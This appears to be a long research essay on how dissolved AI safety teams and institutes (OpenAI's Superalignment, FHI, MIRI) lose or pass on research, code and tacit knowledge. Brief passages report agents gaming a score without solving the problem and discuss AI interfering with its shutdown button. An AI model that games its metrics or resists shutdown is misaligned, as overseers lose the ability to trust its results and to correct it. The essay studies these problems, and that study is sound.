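| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 14 December 2023 | Five months before | 12 |
| Sparse autoencoders | June 2024 | Weeks after | 9 |
| Critic models | Around the start of July 2024 | About six weeks after | 6 |
| Prover-verifier games | July 2024 | About two months after | 6 |

The exact date of the weak-to-strong work comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). The weak-to-strong paper and the autoencoder paper each credit the Superalignment team by name in a footnote. The other two papers are included because Leike, who led the team, is an author of both, and the team had worked on critic models for years. In *William S's Shortform*, William S describes helping to develop model-written critiques there before he became a manager.

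Of these four papers, one appeared in the six months before OpenAI broke up the team and three in the six months after. The increase reflects publication lag, the time between doing research and publishing it, rather than higher output. Training an autoencoder on GPT-4, evaluating it and writing a paper takes more than a few weeks, so most of the work must have taken place while the team existed.

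The lag is longer for conference papers. The conference version of the autoencoder paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), still has the footnote crediting Superalignment's interpretability group. A count based on conference proceedings would therefore include a paper from the team in the year after it ended. A six-month gap would have excluded all three late preprints from the comparison, but conference papers need a gap of a year or more.

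Software releases also lag behind the work. William S managed four people who worked on understanding a language model's features in context, and he resigned on 15 February 2024. Their tool came out in March, and *Transformer Debugger* credits it to the Superalignment team. Judged by release dates alone, the group would appear most productive just after it lost its manager.

The affiliations printed on papers also lag behind. The critic paper lists Leike under OpenAI, although he had resigned about six weeks before it came out. Papers usually name the institution where the authors did the work, so a printed affiliation isn't reliable evidence of where a researcher works now.

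### Where the authors and the subjects went

The four papers have 33 author places and 24 different authors. Leike is the only person on all four. Six people appear on two papers and the other 17 on one, which means much of the collaboration is visible only within a single project. The weak-to-strong paper is the best starting point for tracking people because it is presented as a joint project of one group within the team.

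*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) had twelve authors, at least five of whom published safety research in 2025 or 2026. Leo Gao and Bowen Baker stayed at OpenAI, where they co-wrote an interpretability paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). Collin Burns and Jan Leike, both by then at Anthropic, co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner returned to the weak-to-strong problem in April 2026 with Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Kirchner also co-wrote a follow-up that August with Chen and Wen, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

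At least five of the twelve continued. The other seven may have published work that a longer search would find, or done research that their employers kept private, so the lack of publications found doesn't establish that they stopped. Sutskever's company, for instance, has little reason to reveal its methods while it has nothing on sale.

Former members of the weak-to-strong group are two of the six authors on the 2025 interpretability paper, two of the five on the April 2026 report and one of the three on the August report. The group gets credit for three items under full counting, but only 1.07 under fractional counting. These three are by no means all of the former members' later work, but the difference shows why not every paper with a former member's name on it should count as the old team's output. Most of the effort may have come from people who took up the subject later.

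Research on the topic of weak-to-strong generalization continued after the team ended. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's errors, and finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective. The 2025 paper with Burns and Leike takes a related approach, in which a model labels examples without human labels, so that its answers predict and agree with one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this and similar methods have matched the performance of training on correct labels, and tries to explain why.

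Unsupervised labelling might not count as weak-to-strong research under a strict definition, since it has no weak supervisor. The April 2026 report is a clearer case because it uses the same measure of success as the 2023 paper and takes that paper's method as a baseline. It also tests critic training, so work on a second of Superalignment's subjects continues there in some form. Determining whether work on prover-verifier games continued would require reading the papers that cite the original and judging which of them build on it.

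Wen and colleagues had AI agents do the research. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at best 23 percent of the performance gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine agents working in parallel reached 97 percent within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, covered the result on 20 April. Wen and colleagues also report that one of the two methods they tried on other data failed on code, and that the agents sometimes raised their score without solving the problem. When they applied one of the best ideas to a production model at Anthropic, the improvement was within the range of noise.

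Even so, if agents can run hundreds of hours of experiments for two former members of a team, a steady flow of results no longer implies that a similar number of researchers are at work. Converting such output into researcher-years at the 2023 rate would be a mistake. These results also do not show that the loss of human researchers has stopped mattering, because the authors chose a problem with a clear score, and they expect designing such measures to become the main difficulty.

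In interpretability, by contrast, Gao and his co-authors moved from analysing ordinary models with sparse autoencoders to training models in which almost all the weights are zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For simple programming tasks, the part of the network responsible was roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same training performance. They changed methods for a scientific reason, because an explanation based on autoencoder units may partly reflect the units the researchers chose rather than the model's own mechanism.

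A search for "interpretability" at OpenAI would find this work, but "sparse autoencoders" would miss it. Others have since continued from the OpenAI paper, including in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which Pivotal Research funded. That study cites a post arguing that the circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful to what the model does.

Research continues on both subjects, and people from the old team are still active in each. OpenAI has kept at least two of the researchers and a line of interpretability work. The clearest continuation of weak-to-strong research is at Anthropic. But this doesn't show what the team would have produced by 2026 if it had stayed together and received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Research on both subjects may be progressing much more slowly than it would have.

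### Work that never becomes a paper

A fall in publications can mean that people have stopped working or that they have stopped publishing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons for an AI company to keep safety research private. Competitors might use it to improve their products, foreign governments might learn from it, and attackers might learn how to get around a safeguard. The researchers may also not want to do the work of writing a paper.

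These reasons apply to some subjects more than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish but some research on resisting attacks safer to withhold. Dissolving an interpretability team should therefore visibly reduce the number of papers, but a company could dissolve a team that defended its models against attack without any change in its publication record.

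Internal evaluations are also hard to attribute. A company may summarise the tests it ran on a new model without saying who designed them, which tests failed or how much work went into them. Judged by its paper count, a team like OpenAI's Preparedness, whose main job was to assess risks before release, would appear to have done almost nothing. The difference between its count and Superalignment's would reflect the teams' different jobs.

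Negative results also tend to go unpublished. It is public that the agents' method failed on Anthropic's production model because Wen and colleagues included a short account of the failure in a report about a success. If the failure had been their only result, they might have told their colleagues about it without publishing it.

An employer may change its publishing rules around the time a team ends. Kokotajlo has alleged a chilling effect on publishing at OpenAI, and if he is right, some of any later drop in publications there would have happened even if no safety team had dissolved. One check is whether the employer's other research groups also published less. If they did, the dissolution explains only part of the drop.

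### What counts by laboratory can show

Researchers have systematically counted safety papers to see which subjects laboratories study, not to measure the effects of dissolutions. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Each paper was on one of the companies' websites or had a first author who listed one of them as an affiliation. Each also had to be relevant to developing AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The researchers usually judged relevance from the title and abstract.

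The count ends too soon to show what happened after Superalignment. All four of the papers above fall within its period, including the three that appeared after the team had ended. Its categories are also too broad for this purpose. The largest, "enhancing human feedback", has 31 papers, with the weak-to-strong paper given as an example. OpenAI could have abandoned the weak-to-strong agenda entirely while other research on human feedback kept the category's total up.

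The first-author rule matters when people move. A paper led by a former OpenAI researcher now at Anthropic counts for Anthropic, even if half the work took place at OpenAI. A paper led by a university student, with a former team member as second author, counts for none of the three companies unless one of them puts it on its website. The rule makes sense for describing what companies do, but it would understate what a scattered team's members still contribute.

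Search errors can change the paper count by more than a team's output. An earlier version, which IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* still describes, had 61 papers. The compilers then found that their code had wrongly excluded some arXiv papers, and raised the total to 80. The 19 added papers are almost five times the number in the Superalignment example. Anyone comparing the original count with a later one would have seen an increase that came from fixing the search.

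*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers a longer period and more institutions. It includes 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It sorts them into eight categories and finds that company research is concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation. The papers were hard to sort here too. Several on flattery and persuasion by AI models were placed under alignment or other headings, so the study lists them separately.

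The same study describes a decline in DeepMind's publications on generative AI, the largest of any institution it followed apart from Meta. A company's output can thus fall for reasons unrelated to the end of a safety team. A before-and-after comparison at a single laboratory would attribute the whole change to any dissolution that happened at about the same time.

A count of papers across the whole field understates the loss because the field's growth hides it, as it does in head counts. The number of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences has increased several-fold since 2023. The loss of one team would be visible only in a count of papers on the team's own subject, and if that subject has only a handful of papers a year, one late conference paper could hide the loss.

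### When a project loses its core developers

Code leaves a more detailed record than papers. On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, each saved change (a commit) has an author and a date. Software researchers use these records to calculate a project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would stall it. The name comes from imagining that those developers were hit by a truck.

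*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) calculates a project's truck factor, which is its number of core developers, by estimating who knew each file best. The estimate depends on who created the file and how many of the later changes each developer made. The core developers are the smallest group who were the main authors for at least half the files.

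This method measures authorship, which only approximates knowledge of the code. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), which introduced the method, tested it by asking developers of 67 projects about the results. In 84 percent of the valid answers, developers agreed at least partly that it had found the main authors, but only 53 percent agreed at least partly with the truck factor. Some of the difference may come from people who had written little of the code but understood it well enough to take over.

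For the 2019 study, Avelino and colleagues began with the 500 most popular projects in each of six groups of programming languages. They removed projects that had incomplete histories, had less than two years of activity, contained no real software or were labeled as unmaintained, which left 1,932. Of these, 57 percent had a truck factor of one, and 315 projects (16 percent) had at some point lost all their core developers. Of those 315, 128 (41 percent) recovered because at least one new core developer took over. In 86 percent of the recoveries, only one did.

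The study counted developers as gone if their last commit was at least a year older than the project's most recent one. Applied literally, this rule misses projects in which everybody stops at once, because the last core developer's final commit is then also the project's. The study also left out projects labelled as unmaintained, which removes more of the failures. Both choices probably make the share of projects that lost their developers too low and the recovery rate too high. The rule can also wrongly count developers as gone, since about 18 percent of core developers had at some point been away for more than a year and then returned.

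Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study with 36,464 projects, requiring only 20 stars (users' bookmarks), ten contributors and two years of history. They found that 89 percent of the projects had lost all their core developers at least once, and that 27 percent of those attracted a new core developer. The projects that recovered tended to be older and have more contributors. Less popular projects may well be more fragile, but Nourry and colleagues also checked activity year by year, which may have identified silent projects that the earlier rule missed.

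The recovery rate is 41 percent for popular projects and 27 percent for more ordinary ones. Applying either figure to the code of a dissolved safety team would be unwise, because most open-source projects are meant to continue for as long as people use them, while researchers often release code so that others can check one paper.

### The code Superalignment left behind

Three public repositories connected with Superalignment stopped receiving changes. For two of them, Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects, records the date of the last change, which was 19 July 2024 for the autoencoder code (*openai/sparse_autoencoder*) and 4 June for the debugger (*openai/transformer-debugger*).

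| Repository | Last recorded change | Left open | Copies and stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong | Roughly a year or more before January 2026 | Several questions and proposed changes in late 2024 | 2,529 stars |
| Sparse autoencoders | 19 July 2024 | 6 issues in spring 2025 | 46 copies in spring 2025, 68 by June 2026 |
| Transformer Debugger | 4 June 2024 | 9 issues in spring 2025 | 244 copies and 4,075 stars in spring 2025 |

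The date of the last commit to the weak-to-strong code is imprecise. SourcePulse's *weak-to-strong* lists that commit as a year old, but it gives the same age for the repository, which dates from December 2023. The other dates also need checking before they are used as evidence of lost capacity. A final commit may only correct a spelling mistake, so someone has to read the commit history to find the date of the last substantive change.

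Automatic listings can mislead readers about whether a repository is active. TAAFT's *Sparse autoencoders*, a June 2026 directory entry, lists the autoencoder repository as updated two days earlier. On GitHub that date can change when a user stars a project, even if the code stays the same. A program that relied on the date would classify the repository as active.

The original developers of all three projects appear to have left, judging by the test for lost core developers. How to interpret this result depends on whether each project was finished, superseded or abandoned.

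The weak-to-strong code can most plausibly be called finished. SourceForge's *Weak-to-Strong* describes it as research code that is not fully tested for production but reproduces results similar to those in the paper, a purpose that requires no new features. Even so, outsiders proposed changes. By early 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *openai / weak-to-strong issue stats* had recorded 25 proposed changes from 20 people, of which the maintainers accepted eight. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/weak-to-strong issues and pull requests* shows that others remained open, along with a question about why the language experiments used only tasks with two possible answers.

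That question had been open for about five months. The code contains no answer, but the original team could probably have given one in a few minutes. Their knowledge is a small example of what Naur meant by the theory of a program.

The autoencoder code looks superseded rather than abandoned. OpenAI released trained autoencoders with it, which other people have made easier to use. *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* repackages them for SAE Lens, a widely used library for this kind of research, and Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024) lets visitors explore them in a browser and was still online in 2026. At least one other library trains new autoencoders using the paper's recipe. Gao and colleagues have also released separate code for their later work on sparse models. The rise from 46 to 68 forks (GitHub's term for copies) of the autoencoder repository suggests continued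 interest, though many people fork a repository without changing anything.

The debugger is the most likely of the three to be abandoned. It was a tool for investigating models, so users would benefit from updates as models changed, and its manager left before it was released. Some of its nine open issues may be questions or feature requests, so they don't prove that it stopped working. A better test would be to install it on a current computer, try it on a recent small model, and check the 244 copies for substantial changes. If it fails and nobody has repaired it, the next step would be to find out whether researchers now use another tool or do without one.

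Other people can take over safety software if they need it enough. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, a library for examining the internal activity of language models, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, and Joseph Bloom and then Bryce Meyer took over its maintenance. OpenAI's example of how to use its autoencoders relies on this library. The handover fits Avelino and colleagues' findings from 33 developers who had rescued projects, mainly because they used the software themselves. Their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the original repository.

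TransformerLens had advantages that a dissolved team's code may lack. Many researchers depended on it, and its creator could hand over control because no former employer owned the repository. Nanda also kept working in interpretability, so the new maintainers could ask him about his design choices. OpenAI controls who may change the Superalignment repositories, and several people who could answer such questions about that code now work for a competitor.

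## Case histories of abandoned agendas and tacit knowledge

Learning why research stopped takes an account by somebody who was there, because the reason can't be inferred from an inactive repository or a topic's disappearance from the journals. Few dissolved teams leave such an account, but Sandberg wrote a 92-page history of the Future of Humanity Institute to accompany its closure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has also explained its retreat from technical research in strategy updates, newsletters and fundraising appeals.

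### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The institute did not close for lack of money. In 2018 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. According to Sandberg, much of it went unspent because the faculty had too little administrative capacity to hire people and then froze hiring. Some of the lost capacity was therefore research that never began, which a search for abandoned projects would miss.

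The rest of his explanation is mostly about administration. One of the institute's administrators invented a joke unit of work, the "Oxford", equal to the 308 emails read and written to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Senior appointments from disciplines other than philosophy were nearly impossible to arrange.

Sandberg partly blames the institute itself. He says it neglected university politics, misjudged several times how other parts of the university would take its messages, and badly handled its growth from a small informal group into a larger organisation. Oxford told journalists that it had decided on the closure after reviewing how to organise its research, and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue work in the field. Neither side said the research had failed.

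Most of the work that other bodies took over had moved years before the institute closed. The AI governance group left in 2021. A project on whether insurers' use of the same catastrophe models could endanger the whole industry went to the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford. Research on which jobs machines could take over continued in a series of programmes at the Oxford Martin School. Whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's functional structure into software, had gained its own research community after the institute held a workshop in 2007 and published a roadmap the next year. If the institute had closed in 2010, this work would have been in much greater danger.

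The newer programmes were more exposed to the closure. One of them, Grand Futures, tried to establish the physical limits on what a spacefaring civilisation could achieve. When the institute closed, most of the programme's results were in a book that Sandberg had not yet published. The programme outlasted the institute because he could finish the book anywhere, but it depended heavily on one person's time and health.

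Much of the rest was written down. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists its technical reports, including Eric Drexler's argument that advanced AI could be many specialised services instead of a single agent with its own goals. The numbered series has three reports for 2022 and none for 2023, followed by the history of the institute. The gap is consistent with a gradual decline, although members were still publishing elsewhere.

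According to one member whom Sandberg quotes, the institute could not pass on its combination of unusual people and a particular intellectual culture. The member thought an administrator who copied the institute's structure would be like a cargo cult, reproducing the outward form without what made it work. But the member also thought much of the culture had already spread to other communities, including the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

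Researchers usually came to the institute on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that about 30 percent were offered an extension. The culture survived that turnover for nearly two decades, so it probably depended on a small core who stayed long enough for newcomers to learn from them. If so, the hiring freeze did much of the damage well before the closure, because it stopped newcomers from arriving while the core was still there to teach them.

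### The end of MIRI's technical research

MIRI, a charity in Berkeley, California, has changed course several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on making such systems safe. From 2013 it worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved much more engineering.

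That programme lasted about three years. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI (2024) repeated this verdict in its January 2024 strategy update, which ranked policy and communications above research. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said it had begun scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Dating the loss to 2024, when the last dedicated team left, would therefore omit more than three years of decline.

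MIRI made this decision because it had concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, was progressing far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that governments were more receptive to warnings than it had expected. This reasoning depends heavily on when dangerous AI will arrive. In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Someone who expected it in forty years could accept everything else MIRI said about the research and still want to continue it.

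According to a dissenting note in MIRI's January update, research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and its experience with agent foundations could supply theory for safety standards.

MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Management had considered but rejected giving the team a different focus or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella. In the comments, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the leaders had too little hope in the work to keep supporting it, though he personally thought it was better that the work existed.

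Abram Demski was one of the researchers who left MIRI. His *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) reports that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no grant yet. Much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone into the discussions that ended the team, and later into applications. A head count would show him as a safety researcher throughout. If the discussions and applications took half his time from January to July, he lost about 0.3 of a researcher-year.

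He also expected his research to go faster. His work at MIRI had been highly secretive, and he thought secrecy slowed research down by cutting off outside criticism. He planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public. Some of his MIRI colleagues disagreed with him about secrecy, but if he was right, faster progress made up for part of his loss of salary and colleagues.

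It was less clear that the group would stay together. One commenter, who was helping the researchers find a legal sponsor, wrote that sponsorship would probably work for most of them, but that they had not yet settled on leaders or a common agenda. Another thought they shouldn't try to, since people exploring separate ideas might achieve more. Either way, the agenda has people working on it, but much of the team-specific capital is at risk.

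MIRI continues some technical work. A member of its communications staff said there was "much less than before" in reply to a question from Roko (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) was describing this work as a small amount of in-house alignment research, alongside a communications team of about seven and a group studying how governments could halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduces a running commentary on AI news for general readers.

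A funder could not have detected this change from the charity's spending alone. Yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, but the charity expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025.

### A test for orphaned agendas

Both histories describe research that stopped, research that moved, and research that somebody decided was no longer worth doing. Sorting a particular problem into the right category takes more than an insider's word. It starts with a list of the open problems the team had stated before its decline began. For MIRI, that means before late 2020, and the technical agenda on agent foundations that Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote in 2014 contains a suitable list.

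For each problem, the investigator writes down what would count as addressing it before searching for later work. The search should cover papers that cite the original and publications by former members. It should also include the terms that newer groups use for similar questions, since people often take up an old problem without knowing who stated it first. A second person should classify the results independently.

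| Class | What the search must find | Loss to the field? |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | Later work that states the same problem and tries to solve it | Only if progress is slower |
| Absorbed under another name | Later work on the same question in different terms | Only of any part left out |
| Judged unpromising | A reason, from somebody who knew the work, that concerns the problem itself | No |
| Dropped | Neither later work nor such a reason | Yes: the agenda is orphaned |

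It is hard to tell a problem that people judged unpromising from one that they merely dropped, since any organisation that ends a project can produce a reason afterwards. The date of the decision helps to separate the two. The Future of Humanity Institute gave up the ethics of human enhancement around 2010, long before it closed, when it was growing and nobody was forcing it to cut anything. Sandberg adds that the academic debate had by then settled into fixed positions, so further papers would have changed little. That reason concerns the problem itself, and the field lost little when the institute stopped working on it.

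What researchers work on once they can choose for themselves is also evidence about an abandoned agenda. MIRI's leaders lost hope in agent foundations, but Demski and others chose to continue it, Demski without a salary at first. He says that people inside and outside MIRI advised him to. This suggests that people who knew the work did not all share the leaders' verdict. It doesn't prove that the work is promising, because people get attached to their subjects and retraining takes time and effort. A proof that the problem has no solution, or an experiment that refutes its main assumption, would settle the matter much better than either opinion.

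#### Tiling agents

Demski's main programme is about when an agent that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve a property such as safety. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the central obstacle in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It has to believe that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same proof system, the agent has to trust its own proofs in general. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent therefore can't give its successor the general approval that its rule requires.

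For Demski, the central problem is trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself, which one cannot predict in detail. He wants results that would also tell people when they can trust an AI system. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) suggests getting around part of the obstacle by having the agent prove that proofs of safety will exist later, instead of proving safety directly. This addresses the problem as originally stated, so it belongs in the first class, but it is a small result in a very small literature, and a few resignations could change the classification.

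#### The shutdown problem

Researchers from both institutes wrote *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, 2015). They wanted an agent that does its task normally and shuts down when people press a button. It must not try to cause or prevent the press, and it must build the same behaviour into any successor. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had proposed paying the agent a bonus when the button is pressed:

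bonus = (expected score from the task if nobody presses) − (expected score from shutting down if somebody does)

If the agent expects 100 points from its task and 10 from shutting down, it gets a bonus of 90 for shutting down, so it expects 100 points either way. It then gains nothing by pressing the button or by stopping someone else from pressing it, but it also gains nothing by keeping the button working or by building successors that obey it. The paper left the problem open.

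Work on the problem has continued in several places. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proved in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to influence whether their shutdown button is pressed. He proposes training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. Max Harms, at MIRI, has explored making obedience to correction the agent's only goal. The problem therefore counts as continued, and work on it would probably have gone on even if everyone at both institutes had given up.

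Palisade Research has tested whether current language models interfere with attempts to shut them down. Someone searching carelessly would count these experiments too. They are useful for measuring whether the unwanted behaviour occurs, but they don't look for a design that rules it out.

#### Digital minds

Towards its end, the Future of Humanity Institute ran a programme on digital minds, led by Robert Long, that studied whether AI systems could matter morally and what that would mean for ethics and policy. Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* in November 2024, and Long now leads Eleos AI, an organisation devoted to the subject. The term "AI welfare" has largely replaced "digital minds", so a search for the older term would miss much of the later work.

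Most of the agenda has been absorbed under the name of AI welfare, where research tends to concentrate on systems that exist or may exist soon. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had also asked how a society could work if it contained vast numbers of digital minds alongside people. We would need a separate search to establish whether anybody is still working on these larger political questions.

#### MIRI's programme of 2017

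MIRI's leaders judged its engineering-heavy programme unpromising when the charity was at its largest and spending the most. The timing suggests that they made the decision on the merits. MIRI had made its research private by default because it feared that publication would speed up the development of superintelligence. Outsiders therefore can't read what the programme tried or why it failed, and can't tell whether an idea was refuted or the team was unable to make it work.

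Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, told potential donors in a comment below the 2025 fundraiser post that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had resulted in essentially nothing. His dates don't match those of the 2017 programme, so he may mean its final phase or something else. The programme belongs under "judged unpromising", with a warning that nobody outside MIRI can check that judgement. Even if the judgement was right, the field never received the negative results.

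None of these four examples is a clear case of an orphaned agenda, partly because of how they were chosen. Each has a name and a well-known advocate, and people rarely forget such problems altogether. Smaller questions that appear in one paragraph of a report and interested one person are more likely to disappear. A fair test would examine every problem on the original list, or a random sample.

### How laboratories copied a laser

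The tiling and digital minds agendas continued largely because people who already understood them stayed in research. This leaves open whether strangers could have continued them from the documents. Sociologists have investigated this question in laboratories, where success is easier to see. The best-known study is Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974). A TEA laser produces powerful infrared pulses from carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the first one in 1970, and other groups quickly tried to build their own.

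Collins visited laboratories in Britain and North America and interviewed scientists who were trying to build a laser. He asked where each group had got its information and compared the answers with whether its laser worked. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, and nobody had succeeded with the help of an intermediary who had not built one. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had a working laser, usually over an extended period, though some groups with such contact still failed.

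The builders had difficulty partly because they did not know everything that mattered. For example, the electrical leads from the capacitors had to be short. Some groups had short leads only because of how they had arranged the parts, and could not have told a visitor that this was important. Collins later watched Bob Harrison, a physicist who already had a working laser, build a second one. Their paper, *Building a TEA Laser* (1975), reports that even Harrison had trouble getting a close copy to work.

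The study covered a few laboratories during the first few years of a new device. It shows that copying the device from written sources failed during that time, but not that it could never succeed. Some of the missing information was secret rather than tacit. The groups were competitors, and Collins found that scientists sometimes answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else. Written instructions would have been enough to convey the withheld information if somebody had been willing to write them.

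The length of the leads also stopped being tacit once somebody noticed it. Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) separates knowledge that people happen not to have stated from knowledge they could not state even if they tried. The laser study is much better evidence for the first kind. Careful questioning of the members of a team that is about to close could therefore save a good deal of what they know, but the interviewer has to know what to ask, and the members have to notice what they do by habit.

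Knowledge can stay within one group for a long time. Collins reported in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) that a Moscow group had measured very low energy losses in sapphire crystals, and that Western laboratories failed to match the result for about twenty years. During that time, many Western physicists did not know whether the Russian result was wrong or their own methods were at fault. A group in Glasgow matched the result in 1999, after the Russian and British scientists had spent time in each other's laboratories.

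### Whether weapons designers' knowledge could be lost

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether knowledge could disappear. They interviewed current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories and compared the histories of several countries' bomb programmes. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the technology instead of copying it.

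The nuclear weapon designers described their work as a matter of judgement. Computer models of an explosion simplified the physics, and designers needed years of working with experienced colleagues to learn when to trust the models. The history of early bomb programmes also suggests that this knowledge is hard to transfer. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb a little over two years later. The Soviet Union received detailed descriptions of that bomb from spies, but still needed four years from 1945 to test a close copy. Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947 and needed more than five years to test one, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

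The delays could also have occurred because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which take years to produce. A country could know exactly what to build and still lack the material. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised this, and it makes the dates much weaker evidence than they first appear. The interviews may be biased, because the laboratories faced a possible ban on nuclear tests in the early 1990s, and designers who wanted to continue testing had a reason to say that their skills would fade without it.

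An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s also counts against the argument. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, and after about three person-years of work they produced a design that experts considered credible. But they did not have to build it, and a crude first bomb is much easier to develop than a modern warhead. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected reinvention to be easier than invention, since everyone would know that nuclear weapons were possible, and they did not claim that the knowledge would vanish.

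In the 2000s the United States wanted to make more of a classified warhead material known as Fogbank, which it had last produced in the 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Los Alamos later explained that the original material had depended on an impurity whose importance the first producers had not recognised, so interviewing them before they retired would not have preserved that knowledge.

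### Theory and machine-learning engineering

Agent foundations and most of the Future of Humanity Institute's work need no apparatus. Such theoretical work may still be hard to pass on through papers alone, even though a proof is complete on the page. The historian David Kaiser found something close to Collins's pattern in theoretical physics. His *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) traces the spread of Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organise long calculations. The method was in print from 1949, but in the United States it spread mostly through young researchers who had learned it in person, many of them from Freeman Dyson at Princeton, and then taught it wherever they went next. Soviet physicists had the papers but little contact with the Americans, and adopted it more slowly.

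In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston recalls proving many theorems early in his career about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. The proofs were in the journals, but other mathematicians left the subject, partly because the papers did not convey how he thought about it. When he moved to another field, he spent much more time explaining his way of thinking and publishing material that was less finished, and the field grew.

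Both examples suggest that written theoretical work leaves out researchers' sense of which questions are worth asking and which approaches have already proved disappointing. This omission matters more in a young field such as agent foundations, which has few textbooks or settled methods, than in a mature one. The losses are probably smaller than in Collins's laboratories, though. Soviet physicists did eventually learn the diagrams, and a reader stuck on a proof can at least be sure that it doesn't depend on an unreported physical detail such as the length of a wire.

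Machine-learning code can be copied exactly, so anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can usually repeat a published experiment without understanding it. Repeating it from the paper alone is harder. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined a popular training method and found that most of its advantage over its predecessor came from details in the code that the description of the method presented as minor.

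*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes Edward Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with about 64 percent, far better than the laser builders did from papers alone. When he got stuck on 50 of the papers, he wrote to their authors. He reproduced 85 percent of the papers whose authors replied and 4 percent of those whose authors did not. Authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, so their replies probably don't explain the whole difference. The results also reflect one person's strengths and interests.

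Still, a gap that large fits what happened with Naur's compiler, which newcomers were able to extend once they could ask the original developers questions. Confidentiality terms could prevent former members of a safety team from giving such help. Lost knowledge about the largest training runs is harder to rebuild, since few people outside the big companies can afford to repeat one and learn from their mistakes. Knowing how to keep such a run stable, or which warning signs matter, may be harder to pass on through publication than code is, as was the case with the knowledge needed to build Collins's laser.

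### Few cases, told by insiders

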